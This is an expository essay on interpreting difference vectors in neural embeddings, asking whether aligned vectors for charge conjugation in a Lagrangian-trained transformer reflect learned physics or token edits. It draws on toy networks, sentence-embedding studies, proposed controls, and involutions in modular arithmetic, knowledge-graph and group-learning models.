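Suppose a network gives every token t a random vector e(t) and every position i a random vector p(i), all of length 1 and in many dimensions. It represents a sequence of n tokens by adding them all up:

v = e(t₁) + … + e(tₙ) + p(1) + … + p(n)

The Higgs field takes seven tokens, FIELD SPIN 0 SU2 2 U1 1. Its conjugate has the same seven plus a minus sign, so the conjugate minus the field is e(−) + p(8). Every other seven-token scalar that gains one minus sign has the same difference vector, so the cosine is 1. For a five-token scalar such as FIELD SPIN 0 U1 5, the difference is e(−) + p(6). This shares only e(−) with the Higgs vector, so their cosine is about 1/2, which in 1,024 dimensions is 16 standard deviations from zero. Edits that replace one token with another align even better. Changing the weak label from 2 to 3 gives e(3) − e(2) for fields of any length.

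A shuffled-partner baseline doesn't detect this problem. If each field is paired with the conjugate of another field, the two sequences differ in other labels as well as the minus sign, so the shuffled vectors are less parallel than the true ones. With enough scalar pairs, this untrained network would easily pass the permutation test.

It would be useless for physics because it ignores token order. Conjugating a colourless left-handed fermion with positive hypercharge adds a minus sign in one slot and removes one from another, so the fermion and its conjugate get the same vector.

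A second untrained network solves this by adding up a random vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens instead. Reversing a triplet's colour removes the pair "SU3 3" and adds "SU3 −" and "− 3". The same three pairs change for every coloured field, so all the colour vectors lie along one line. The helicity vectors do too, because the minus sign is always added or removed between HEL and 1. Hypercharge is different because the number after the minus sign varies. Reversing 1/3 changes "U1 −", "− 1" and "U1 1", while reversing 4/7 changes "U1 −", "− 4" and "U1 4". Only "U1 −" is shared, so the cosine is about 1/3.

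Word2vec treats each word as a single unit, without using its spelling, so a shared edit can't explain the king-and-queen results. The risk arises when an item takes several tokens, as sentences and Lagrangians do.

### Wording and meaning in sentence embeddings

Trained networks can behave much like these toy networks. Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, collected about 4,200 pairs of English sentences that differed by one of 60 simple edits, such as replacing "man" with "woman" or adding "sad". They subtracted the embeddings in each pair and clustered the difference vectors without using labels for the edits. With the best of seven embedding models, the agreement between clusters and edits was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The average over the seven models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.25 when they added the embeddings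 instead of subtracting them.

Some edits of the same kind were hard to tell apart on a map of the difference vectors from the ELMo model. Removing "two" from the start of a sentence looked the same as removing "three", and removing "white" looked the same as removing "black". Edits that changed word order or punctuation gave the most scattered vectors.

Barančíková and Bojar point out a simple explanation for the ELMo result. They made each sentence embedding by averaging the vectors of the sentence's words, so replacing one word may change the average by little more than the difference between the two words' vectors. The first toy network worked the same way, except that its vectors were random rather than trained.

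The same researchers then tried less mechanical changes. For *COSTRA 1.0* (Barančíková and Bojar, 2019), they had 12 annotators rewrite Czech sentences in 15 ways, for example as a paraphrase, with the opposite meaning, or with the words rearranged into nonsense. They embedded the sentences with LASER, a multilingual model, and compared each rewrite with its original. Vector similarity is the average cosine between the two embeddings. String similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the number of single-character edits separating the two sentences to their combined length.

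| Rewrite | Vector similarity | String similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit that changes the meaning | 0.945 | 0.887 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.902 | 0.821 |
| Nonsense | 0.881 | 0.675 |
| Paraphrase | 0.827 | 0.556 |
| Generalisation | 0.739 | 0.512 |

Sentences with the opposite meaning had embeddings closer to the original's than paraphrases did. Across the types of rewrite, the correlation between vector and string similarity was 0.934, and Barančíková and Bojar concluded that the embeddings were superficial. However, they calculated the correlation from the average for each type, which leaves out the variation between individual sentences. The types also differ in both wording and meaning, so the correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

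In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) kept word overlap constant in two small sets of sentences. The pattern then mostly reversed, with opposites moving the embedding further than paraphrases in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Models also differ in how much wording affects them. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with "fuzzed" ones, which have only superficial changes. Some models correctly placed the negated sentences further from the original, while others placed the fuzzed ones further away. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that larger embedding models generally handle negation better, except in one model family. An older model like LASER is therefore a poor guide to how strongly wording affects any other network.

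The effect of a small edit also depends on which token is replaced. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and measured how far the embedding moved, using a version of the language model BERT trained to classify film reviews. The replacements that moved it least were mostly of punctuation marks and numbers, while replacing rare words moved it more. For the five least disruptive replacements in each of 500 reviews, the shift generally grew from layer to layer but shrank in the last layer.

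Training should make the Lagrangian model much more sensitive to a minus sign in a field than a film review model is to a comma, because the sign determines which terms the Lagrangian may contain, while a comma rarely affects whether a review is positive. The film review experiment also measured only the length of each shift, whereas the conjugation test depends on its direction.

### Separating spelling from meaning

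An operation can produce parallel vectors through spelling, meaning, or both. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, separated spelling from meaning in the language model Llama-2-7b. A subspace is a subset of the directions in an embedding space, like a plane within a room.

Feucht and colleagues started from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one position to another. Some heads copy the exact tokens of an earlier word, while others copy its meaning. Each head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix, which determines what information it passes on. The researchers summed the matrices of the 80 heads that best copy meaning to make a "concept lens", and did the same with 80 token-copying heads to make a "token lens". Multiplying a word's vector by a lens brings out the kind of information its heads copy.

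They then repeated the king-and-queen arithmetic in four steps:

1. Put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and run the model.
2. Take the vector of the word's last token at a chosen layer.
3. Multiply it by the concept lens, the token lens or, for comparison, the sum of the matrices of all the heads. Also keep a copy of the raw vector.
4. Check whether, for example, Athens − Greece + China has Beijing as its nearest neighbour among all the words in the task.

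On analogies of this kind, the raw vectors gave the right answer 47% of the time and the concept lens 80%. The search was easier than one over a whole vocabulary because it covered only the words in the task, but harder than the usual version because it could return the input words.

The concept lens was also best for family words such as "uncle" and "aunt", while the token lens was best for spelling changes such as "code" to "coding". Both lenses worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for verb endings such as "search" to "searches". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the verb ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. They did not expect good results for opposites such as "possible" and "impossible", which form an involution.

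Plural nouns show why raw vectors are ambiguous. The vectors from "cow" to "cows" and from "spoon" to "spoons" could be parallel because both words gain an "s", because both go from one thing to several, or for both reasons. Irregular plurals can help separate these explanations, since "child" and "children" have the same relation with a different change of spelling. The Lagrangian notation in the model's input has no such exceptions. It marks every conjugation with minus signs, so a direction for the edit and a direction for the operation would look the same.

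### The Lagrangian study's minimal-change controls

Koay and colleagues recognised the problem in both versions of their paper. In January, they looked at random pairs of fields that differed in only a few tokens. The cosines had the same flat distribution as those of other random pairs, so they concluded that small token changes did not explain the preferred axis. But these vectors came from the three-dimensional t-SNE map, where even unrelated directions give a flat distribution and parallel vectors may not stay parallel. The check could therefore have missed an effect that was clear in the original vectors.

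In July, Koay and colleagues replaced this check with four kinds of minimal-change vector:

| Pairs compared | Absolute cosines |
|---|---|
| Random fields whose token differences include a minus sign | Broad, similar to random fields |
| Random fields with fewer than three token differences | Sharp peak at 0 |
| Random fields that meet both conditions | Sharp peak at 0 |
| A field before and after a random insertion or removal of a minus sign | Sharp peak at 0 |

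They write that this confirms the conjugation axes are learned and linked to physical properties, rather than superficial effects of small edits alone. The results do rule out the simplest version of that explanation. In the first toy network, a minus sign moves the embedding in a similar direction wherever it appears, so random insertions would have cosines of at least 1/2. In the trained model, the distribution of these cosines peaks at 0.

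Conjugation keeps both the edit and the slot fixed, but none of the four controls does. Inserting minus signs at random keeps the edit fixed but varies the slot. An 18-token field has 19 places for a new minus sign, so two random insertions use the same place only about 5% of the time. The distribution could therefore peak at 0 even if every insertion in a given slot produced exactly the same vector. Many of the edited sequences are also nonsense, with a minus sign before SPIN or after a slash, and training did not require the model to treat them consistently.

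Choosing random pairs of fields that differ in only a few tokens also varies the edit. Two positive fractions with one-digit numerators and denominators differ by at most two replaced tokens, so many of these pairs differ only in the digits of the hypercharge. One pair might change 1/3 to 2/5 and another 7/4 to 7/8, and there is no reason for the two pairs' vectors to be parallel.

The control that requires only a minus sign among the differences produces nearly the same distribution as the ordinary random baseline. This is expected, because about 85% of random pairs differ in at least one minus sign when we compare their fields slot by slot.

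How the researchers counted differences also matters, but the appendix doesn't specify this. If they compared the two sequences position by position, a minus sign inserted before the 3 in the colour slot would shift all the later tokens and create many differences. The controls limited to fewer than three differences would then exclude the pairs most like conjugation. If they counted an inserted minus sign as one difference, those controls would include pairs that differ only in helicity or only in colour. Such pairs have closely aligned vectors, so the distribution should have a noticeable share of high values as well as the peak at 0.

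### Separate axes for colour, helicity and charge

When Koay and colleagues reversed one label at a time, colour and helicity each had a sharp axis that lined up with full conjugation. Hypercharge had no such axis, and its vectors were poorly aligned with full conjugation, though not perpendicular to it. They conclude that colour and helicity together produce most of the fermion axis, while hypercharge adds variation.

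These comparisons keep both the edit and the slot fixed, but the edit is itself part of the operation. A sharp colour axis could mean that the network represents triplets and antitriplets as opposites, or only that it responds consistently to a minus sign between SU3 and 3.

Hypercharge seems to offer a way to decide. Reversing it also adds or removes one minus sign in one slot, yet it gives no sharp axis. If a fixed edit in a fixed slot were enough to align the vectors, hypercharge should have behaved like colour and helicity. This is the best evidence in the study against a purely surface explanation, but it rules out only the version in which the neighbouring tokens make no difference. In the colour slot a 3 always follows the minus sign, and in the helicity slot 1/2 always does. In the hypercharge slot, any of 55 different numbers can follow it. The second toy network therefore gives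 nearly the same pattern as the trained model:

| Vectors compared | First toy network (ignores order) | Second toy network (neighbouring tokens) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reversed | 1/2 or 1 | 1 | Sharp peak near 1 |
| Helicity reversed | 1/2 or 1 | 1 | Sharp peak near 1 |
| Hypercharge reversed | 1/2 or 1 | 1/3, or 1 if the numerators match | Broad |
| Minus sign at random | 1/2 or 1 | Mostly 0 | Sharp peak at 0 |
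| Colour with helicity | 1/2 or 1 | 0 | Closely aligned |

The second toy network fails only on the last row. It gives colour and helicity unrelated directions, while Koay and colleagues describe the two axes as aligned. That suggests training has produced more than a response to local edits. But this is only one alignment, and two directions often align by chance when the effective dimension is only about 3.

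The fermion peak is harder for the toy network to reproduce. If colour, helicity and hypercharge contribute equally, two pairs of coloured fermions with different numerators have absolute cosines between roughly 0.1 and 0.8, because the minus signs appear and disappear in different combinations. A peak near 1 requires helicity to contribute much more than the other labels, or the separate axes to align. The trained model must have learned one or both of these properties, since nothing in the notation makes one minus sign more important than another. But a network could learn to separate left-handed from right-handed fields without learning conjugation.

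Koay and colleagues suggest that the charge vectors did not align because most of the variation between fields is in the hypercharge, which may make it difficult for the model to separate a change of sign from any other change of charge. Their accuracy tests support this, since the model seems to have memorised combinations of charges instead of learning to add them. If it had placed the hypercharges in order along a straight line, reversing the sign would always have moved a field along that line, and the charge vectors would have aligned too.

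### Controls that would separate the edit from the operation

Five further controls could separate the two explanations. Researchers have tried versions of most of them on other networks or for other purposes:

| Control | Result if the edit alone causes the alignment | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same design | Vectors still align | Untrained language models, with other measures |
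| Same edit without the operation | Vectors still align | Plurals in speech models |
| Equivalent spellings | A new spelling moves the embedding as much as a new meaning | Accuracy of the Lagrangian model, and rewritten sentences |
| Layer-by-layer measurement | Alignment is there from the first layers | Speech models |
| Second token scheme | Alignment changes with the notation | None in the Lagrangian study |

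An untrained network with random weights has no knowledge of physics, so any alignment it shows comes from the input and the design. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline to check a different method, sparse autoencoders, which break embeddings down into many separate features. The study applied them to trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models and scored how well another model could describe each feature. The scores were often similar, but the features differed. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the randomised models they continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

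*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer gap between trained and untrained models in its search for features. Three untrained models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings, which the random weights preserve. These similarities could also align difference vectors.

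Koay and colleagues do not report an untrained baseline. An untrained version of their model would spread attention fairly evenly over the tokens, so the vector at the start marker should behave much like the first toy network. Colour vectors would align, but so would random insertions of a minus sign. If training removed the alignment for random insertions but kept it for colour vectors, that would be good evidence that the network had learned which minus signs matter. Heap and colleagues found that randomised weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model than the original starting weights did, so both baselines are worth testing.

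Some words sound like plurals but aren't. "Those" is "though" with a "z" sound at the end, just as "daughters" is "daughter" with a "z" sound. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, used such false friends to test what the plural direction in a speech network represents. They took the difference vector of a real pair, such as "shirt" and "shirts", added it to another word, and measured how high the right answer ranked among 334,008 recorded words. For comparison, a vector between two random words gave an average rank of about 94,000.

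In Wav2Vec, the original speech network, the average rank was 6.7 for real plurals and 76 for analogies with false friends. In a version of its vectors that the researchers had adapted to tell words apart, the ranks were 1 and 8.4. All of these are far better than chance, so most of what looked like a direction for plurals also works for words that are not plurals. If the researchers had tested only real plurals, they could easily have concluded that the network represented grammatical number.

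The direction represented more than a final sound, though. Starting from "bay", it led to "bays" much more often than to "base". "Base" adds an "s" sound where the English plural rule requires a "z". Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the network represents a regular sound pattern of English, which is more abstract than the edit but less abstract than the plural.

The Lagrangian model allows a similar test without retraining. Changing the weak label from 2 to 3 is a fixed edit in a fixed slot, unrelated to conjugation, and 999 pairs of fields differ only in this way. If their vectors peak near 1 as sharply as the colour vectors do, then the model simply produces a sharp peak when one label changes. A researcher could also put a minus sign before a meaningless colour label, such as SU3 7, and check whether the resulting vector points along the colour axis.

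Writing a charge of 1/2 as 2/4 changes the tokens but not the field. Koay and colleagues used such spellings to test accuracy, but not the direction of the conjugation vector. A network that represents the charge itself should place the two spellings close together and give them nearly the same conjugation vector. Comparing the vectors would test whether the digits matter, but not whether the minus sign does, because both spellings use a minus sign for the opposite charge.

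*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compares edits that change the meaning of ordinary sentences with rewrites that preserve it. The rewrites also changed the geometry strongly, sometimes more than the edits did. The paper notes that its edits change both content and wording, so they can't isolate the effect of meaning. Unreduced fractions separate meaning from wording much more cleanly.

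When measured layer by layer, alignment that comes from the input alone should be present in the early layers, while alignment that comes from calculation should grow as the network combines the tokens. In the speech study, analogies worked better than chance in every layer, improved up to the eighth or ninth of 12, and got worse in the last ones, which suggests that the network built on a pattern already partly present in its early layers. Koay and colleagues used only the last encoder layer. The earlier layers are just as easy to read, but each needs its own random and shuffled baselines because the effective dimension can differ between layers. The start marker is uninformative before the first layer because its vector there is the same for every field.

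A researcher could train the same network on the same theories but replace the minus signs with names, such as TRIPLET and ANTITRIPLET for colour and LEFT and RIGHT for helicity, so that the two labels share no token. If the colour and helicity axes still lined up, the minus sign could not be the reason. However, each label would still change by a fixed edit in a fixed slot, so a sharp colour axis would be as ambiguous as before.

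Giving every field its own single token would remove that ambiguity, because a field and its conjugate would then share no tokens, just as "king" and "queen" share none. Koay and colleagues mention this option in a footnote and reject it because it would make the notation less flexible. The Lagrangians in the network's output would need the new tokens too. Otherwise the network would still have to produce minus signs for every conjugate, and that regular edit could shape its embeddings through the output. Of the five controls, this one requires the most computation, but it is feasible, since training the original model took about a week on an A100 GPU.

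## Can a network learn an operation without a single shared direction?

A network can learn an exact rule that maps every item to its partner even when the difference vectors between partners are at right angles. How well these vectors align depends on how many directions the operation reverses. A reflection reverses one, but networks trained on modular arithmetic tend to use several directions. A network that fails an alignment test may therefore still have learned the operation.

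### Mirrors

Because a constant shift can't undo itself, the simplest way to represent an involution is a mirror. Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, use the standard formula for reflecting a vector x:

Ref(x) = x − 2 [(x − c) · a / (a · a)] a

Here a is a vector perpendicular to the mirror and c is any point on it. The difference vector is then

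x − Ref(x) = 2 [(x − c) · a / (a · a)] a

The part in square brackets is a single number, so every difference vector is a multiple of a. Each vector's length is twice the distance from x to the mirror, and its sign depends on which side x is on. The absolute cosine does not depend on length or sign, so it is 1 for every pair of difference vectors. Averaging the vectors without first making their signs consistent would be a mistake, because vectors from opposite sides of the mirror can cancel.

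A mirror can swap every pair only if the difference vectors are parallel and the mirror passes through the midpoint of each pair. In the earlier example, with "man" and "woman" at 0 and 2 on a line and "king" and "queen" at 5 and 7, the difference vectors are identical. But the midpoints are at 1 and 6, so no single mirror swaps both pairs.

### Operations that reverse several directions

A mirror is only one kind of linear involution. Let T be any matrix that gives back the original vector when applied twice, and split each vector into two parts:

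x₊ = (x + Tx) / 2 and x₋ = (x − Tx) / 2

The two parts add up to x. Applying T leaves x₊ alone and turns x₋ into −x₋. The difference vector is therefore

x − Tx = 2x₋

All the difference vectors lie in the subspace that T reverses. If that subspace has k dimensions and the vectors spread evenly over it, their mean squared cosine is 1/k, and a typical cosine is about 1/√k. In a network with 1,024 coordinates, some possible involutions are:

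| Involution | Directions reversed | Typical absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a mirror | 1 | 1 |
| Half-turn in one plane | 2 | 0.71 |
| Changing the sign of ten coordinates | 10 | 0.32 |
| Conjugating 512 complex numbers | 512 | 0.044 |
| Changing the sign of every coordinate | 1,024 | 0.031 |

Complex numbers are the most awkward case for the test. A network that stored 512 complex numbers as pairs of coordinates, and represented conjugation by conjugating each one, would follow the textbook definition exactly. But its typical cosine would be 0.044, barely above the 0.031 expected from random directions.

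The quantity k is best read as an effective dimension, meaning the number of reversed directions along which the items differ. If an involution reverses ten coordinates but the items vary in only one of them, the difference vectors are still parallel, so a high cosine doesn't show that the operation reverses only one direction.

The reversed part can also be missing. For example, a network trained only to report a field's spin doesn't need to distinguish a field from its conjugate, because the two have the same spin. Training could push their embeddings together until x₋ was close to zero. The remaining differences would be small and might point in any direction, and the cosine would not show how small they were because it ignores length. Comparing the length of the difference vectors with the usual distance between unrelated items would show it.

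### Inverses on a circle

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 11, they run from 0 to 10 and then start again, so 8 + 5 = 2. The inverse of a number is what you add to it to get 0. The inverse of 3 is 8, and the inverse of 8 is 3. Inverting any number twice returns the original, so inversion is an involution.

Suppose a network places each number a, modulo p, on a circle:

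x(a) = (cos(2πfa/p), sin(2πfa/p))

The whole number f is the frequency, the number of times the sequence goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. Replacing a with −a keeps the cosine and reverses the sign of the sine. Inversion is therefore the same reflection as complex conjugation, and the difference vectors, (0, 2 sin(2πfa/p)), are all parallel.

On one circle, neighbouring numbers modulo 113 are only about 3 degrees apart. A network can separate them better by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers close together on one circle are far apart on another. Inversion then flips the sign of the sine on every circle, and the difference vector has one independent coordinate for each frequency.

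Two frequencies are enough to spoil the alignment. With p = 11 and frequencies 1 and 2, the sine coordinates of the difference vectors are:

- for 1 and its inverse 10: (1.08, 1.82)
- for 3 and its inverse 8: (1.98, −0.56)

The cosine between them is 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. But the rule, which keeps the cosines and reverses the sines, is as simple and exact as before.

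For a large prime p and equally strong frequencies, the typical absolute cosines are as follows. The last column gives the values when each number is assigned the inverse of another number.

| Frequencies | True inverses | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| All (p − 1)/2 | 0 | 0 |

With one to eight frequencies, the true pairs are better aligned than the shuffled ones, because their difference vectors use only the sine components, while the shuffled pairs' vectors also use the cosine components. A shuffled-partner baseline could therefore detect inversion that a researcher would miss by looking only for cosine similarities that peak near 1.

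In the last row, every frequency is present at equal strength, so the embeddings of all the numbers are exactly the same distance apart. Any two difference vectors with no endpoint in common are therefore perpendicular, whether or not they join true inverses. Reversing the sines still inverts every number, but the distances between the embeddings contain no information about which numbers are inverses.

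### Rotations instead of translations

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix rather than a shift. Multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix should give a result closer to the right answer's vector than to any other concept's.

The test used the numbers 0 to 9 and nine operations, from subtracting 4 to adding 4, all modulo 10, which makes 90 facts. After training on 70 of them, using vectors with just two coordinates, the system got all 90 right. It had arranged the numbers around a circle and learned each operation as a rotation. Adding 1, for instance, turned a vector by about 108 degrees, or three tenths of a circle.

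An alignment test would have missed this operation, because the arrows from each number to the next point in ten evenly spaced directions around the circle. They add up to roughly zero, and the average signed cosine between two of them is about −0.11. Adding 5, unlike adding 1, is an involution. On this circle it would be a half-turn, and its difference vectors would also point all around the circle.

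Paccanaro and Hinton also trained the system on two family trees, with 112 facts about relations such as spouse, sibling and parent. With two coordinates, it gave several married couples identical vectors, including Christopher and Penelope. This makes some sense, because the two have the same children, nephews and nieces. But it also made each of them their own spouse, and the system got 14 of the 112 facts wrong. With three coordinates, it got them all right. These couples are a real example of difference vectors shrinking to zero, partly because two coordinates were too few.

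Later work on knowledge graphs ran into the same problem. A knowledge graph is a large set of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", and the task is to fill in missing ones. TransE, an influential method, represents each relation as a translation, so the first item's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the second item's vector. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *RotatE* that for symmetric relations such as marriage, the relation's vector then has to be zero, and training pushes the two items' vectors together.

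RotatE represents each item as a list of complex numbers, and each relation rotates every number by its own angle. A symmetric relation can leave some numbers unchanged and rotate the others by 180 degrees. In a trained 500-dimensional model of WordNet, a database of word meanings, the angles for "similar to" were all either 0 or 180 degrees. If half of the 500 complex numbers were rotated by 180 degrees, the reversed subspace would have 500 real dimensions, and the typical cosine between difference vectors would be about 0.045.

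*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Yang, Sha and Hong, 2020) describes a symmetric relation as one that is its own inverse. This makes it easy to check which methods can represent an involution. The only translation that is its own inverse is the one that moves nothing. Two rotations of a plane are their own inverses, the rotation by 0 degrees and the rotation by 180 degrees.

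Most of RotatE's published advantage over TransE on FB15k, a dataset with many symmetric and inverse relations, came from a better training procedure rather than from rotations. Sun and colleagues scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the method's ranking. RotatE scored 0.797, compared with a published score of 0.463 for TransE, but TransE rose to 0.735 when they retrained it with RotatE's procedure. On FB15k-237, where composition of relations matters more, the retrained TransE almost matched RotatE, at 0.332 against 0.338.

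The gap is much larger on WN18RR, a version of WordNet in which almost every word has a symmetric relation. A retrained TransE scored 0.223 and RotatE scored 0.476, although this TransE had only 50 dimensions and was trained with a different objective. The results are consistent with the algebra, but they don't measure very precisely how much using translations lowers the score.

### One mirror or many

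Ishibashi and colleagues wanted a rule that turns "king" into "queen" and "queen" into "king" without being told which word is masculine, and that leaves words such as "person" unchanged. They used reflection in a mirror, which does both if the neutral words lie on the mirror.

They trained one version with a single mirror for each relation and another in which a small network chose a different mirror for each word. For comparison, they added or subtracted a difference vector, after telling the method which class the input word belonged to, and they also trained an ordinary network with no mirror. The table gives the percentage of test words that each method turned into the right partner, using word2vec:

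| Method | Male–female | Singular–plural | Capital–country | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mirror per relation | 20.8 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| A mirror for each word | 41.7 | 22.0 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Difference vector, class known | 62.5 | 4.0 | 64.0 | – |
| Network with no mirror | 8.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 35.9 |

The search could return the input word, which makes this task harder than the usual king-and-queen test. The test sets were small, except the one for antonyms. The male–female set had 12 pairs, so 20.8% is 5 words out of 24.

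Still, word2vec clearly doesn't represent these relations with a single mirror. The single mirror got no plurals right, even though inflectional relations, which include plurals, had the highest pairing consistency in the study by Fournier and colleagues. A reflection can miss the right word even when the difference vectors are more parallel than expected by chance, because they may not be parallel enough or their midpoints may not be close enough to one mirror.

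The version with a mirror for each word did better on all four relations, and also with GloVe embeddings, where it reached 76% on capitals and countries. It left more than 99% of the neutral words unchanged, while the network with no mirror left only 0 to 3% unchanged with word2vec. But choosing a mirror for each word loses part of the appeal of mirrors, as Ishibashi and colleagues acknowledge. The mirror chosen for "king" may differ from the one chosen for "queen", so applying the rule twice may not return the original word.

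These methods show which rules fit a set of vectors, or which rules a system can learn when its design supports them. Networks trained on algebra are a better test of what a network does when it isn't designed around particular rules.

### What networks learn from modular addition

Modular addition became a standard exercise because it is small enough for researchers to analyze the trained network in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Nanda and colleagues examined transformers with one hidden layer in 2023 and found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights and internal vectors. For each frequency, the network had placed the numbers on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles.

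With equally strong frequencies, the typical cosine between the difference vectors from numbers to their inverses would fall from 0.58 for three frequencies to 0.35 for eight. None of these networks would show a peak near 1, even though they represent the numbers in a way that makes inversion trivial.

McCracken and colleagues report that networks with a single hidden layer and no attention used more frequencies, ⌊n/2⌋ for addition modulo n. When n is odd, that is every available frequency. If these frequencies also had equal strengths, the difference vectors would be exactly perpendicular.

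However, the waves can have unequal strengths, which brings back some alignment. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network for addition modulo 20 whose inputs combine three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The typical cosine for inversion in those inputs would be about 0.7, because the strongest wave contributes most of each difference vector. The paper also notes that researchers have found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic.

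The several frequencies can be hard to see when inspecting a network's internals. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the neurons of a two-layer network, each of which learns a single frequency, combine into a complete algorithm. A researcher testing inversion could improve the test by separating the embedding by frequency before taking cosines. The difference vectors on each circle should then be parallel.

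Two networks may use the same circles but compute with them differently, so the embeddings alone can't show which method a network uses. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out two mechanisms that Zhong and colleagues described in 2023. A "clock" adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. A "pizza" adds the two vectors themselves, giving a sum that points halfway between them and nearly vanishes when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

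Researchers then tried to extend the account to groups in general. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Bracketing doesn't affect the result, one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the shuffles of a deck of cards form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn all group operations by the same mechanism, representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices.

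The proposal did not hold up in its original form. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining every element of a smaller group inside the larger one with the same fixed element. The two teams examined the internals of the same kind of network in far more detail than a cosine plot provides and still reached different conclusions, which is a reason for caution when interpreting geometry.

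### An exact inverse with a cosine of zero

*Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning* (Huh, 2025) introduces HyperCube, a network that represents each element by a matrix instead of a vector and combines elements by multiplying their matrices. The design therefore fixes the mechanism before training. An extra term in the training objective favours unitary matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors.

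When Huh trained HyperCube on part of a group's multiplication table, it learned a matrix ρ(g) for each element g with two useful properties. Multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination, and taking the inverse of an element corresponds to transposing its matrix and conjugating the entries:

ρ(g⁻¹) = ρ(g)†

This one rule works for every element. But suppose a researcher writes out each n × n matrix as a list of n² numbers and runs the alignment test. The dot product of the lists for g and h is

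Tr[ρ(g)† ρ(h)] = Tr[ρ(g⁻¹h)]

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the representation that HyperCube learns, the trace is n for the identity and 0 for every other element. The dot product is therefore 0 unless g and h are the same, so the matrices of different elements are perpendicular. This makes the difference vectors of separate inverse pairs perpendicular too, so every cosine in the test is exactly 0.

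For groups and similar operations with 97 to 120 elements, HyperCube needed about 18% of the table's entries to fill in the rest perfectly. A version that used the same matrices for inputs and outputs needed about 5% for groups, and learned up to 1,000 times faster than a transformer. On modular subtraction, which isn't a group operation, HyperCube reused the matrices for addition with some of them transposed.

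These results show that a learned inverse can be exact yet undetectable from the cosines. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because HyperCube's design, unlike an ordinary transformer's, favours matrices of this kind.

### Commutativity and the missing identity

Other properties of a group show up differently in the geometry. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers and simpler networks to combine two elements of a group. They then looked in the networks for three concepts they had not taught: commutativity, subgroups and the identity. The groups were modular addition with up to 512 numbers, permutations of four to six objects, and the rotations and reflections of regular polygons.

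An operation is commutative if the order of its two inputs doesn't matter, as in 3 + 8 = 8 + 3. Swapping the inputs is an involution, but a network that has learned commutativity should treat the two orders as equivalent. The evidence for this is a short difference vector between its representations of the two orders, rather than a shared direction.

Two orders of the same sum have the same answer, which could make their internal vectors similar even if the network hasn't learned that addition is commutative. Kvinge and colleagues therefore compared these pairs with pairs of different sums that had the same answer. In transformers trained on addition modulo 100, the vectors for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 would typically be more similar than those for 3 + 8 and 5 + 6. The networks also began to give the same output for both orders of a sum earlier in training than they did for different sums with the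 same answer.

In a harder test, the researchers removed one number from the training inputs altogether. The networks still gave the same answer in both orders more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses, but they did not become consistent. Kvinge and colleagues describe each result as fairly weak on its own and conclude that the networks learned some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one. Commutativity is also easier for transformers to learn because they use the same embedding for a number in either position.

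They found no sign that the networks had learned the identity. Accuracy on questions such as 7 + 0 rose together with accuracy on other questions, and no network could reliably answer "g plus the identity" for an element g that was missing from its training data. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each element enters the network as an arbitrary symbol and the output symbols have separate weights. Without examples of g, the network cannot learn which output corresponds to g, even if it has learned that the identity changes nothing.

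*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a four-layer transformer could recognise the identity in a different kind of task. The transformer's input was a long list of facts such as "ab = c", drawn from small groups. The letters changed meaning with every list, so the network had to infer from the list which letter was the identity. On questions designed to test this, with no matching fact to copy, it was right 99% of the time after 50 facts and 100% after 100.

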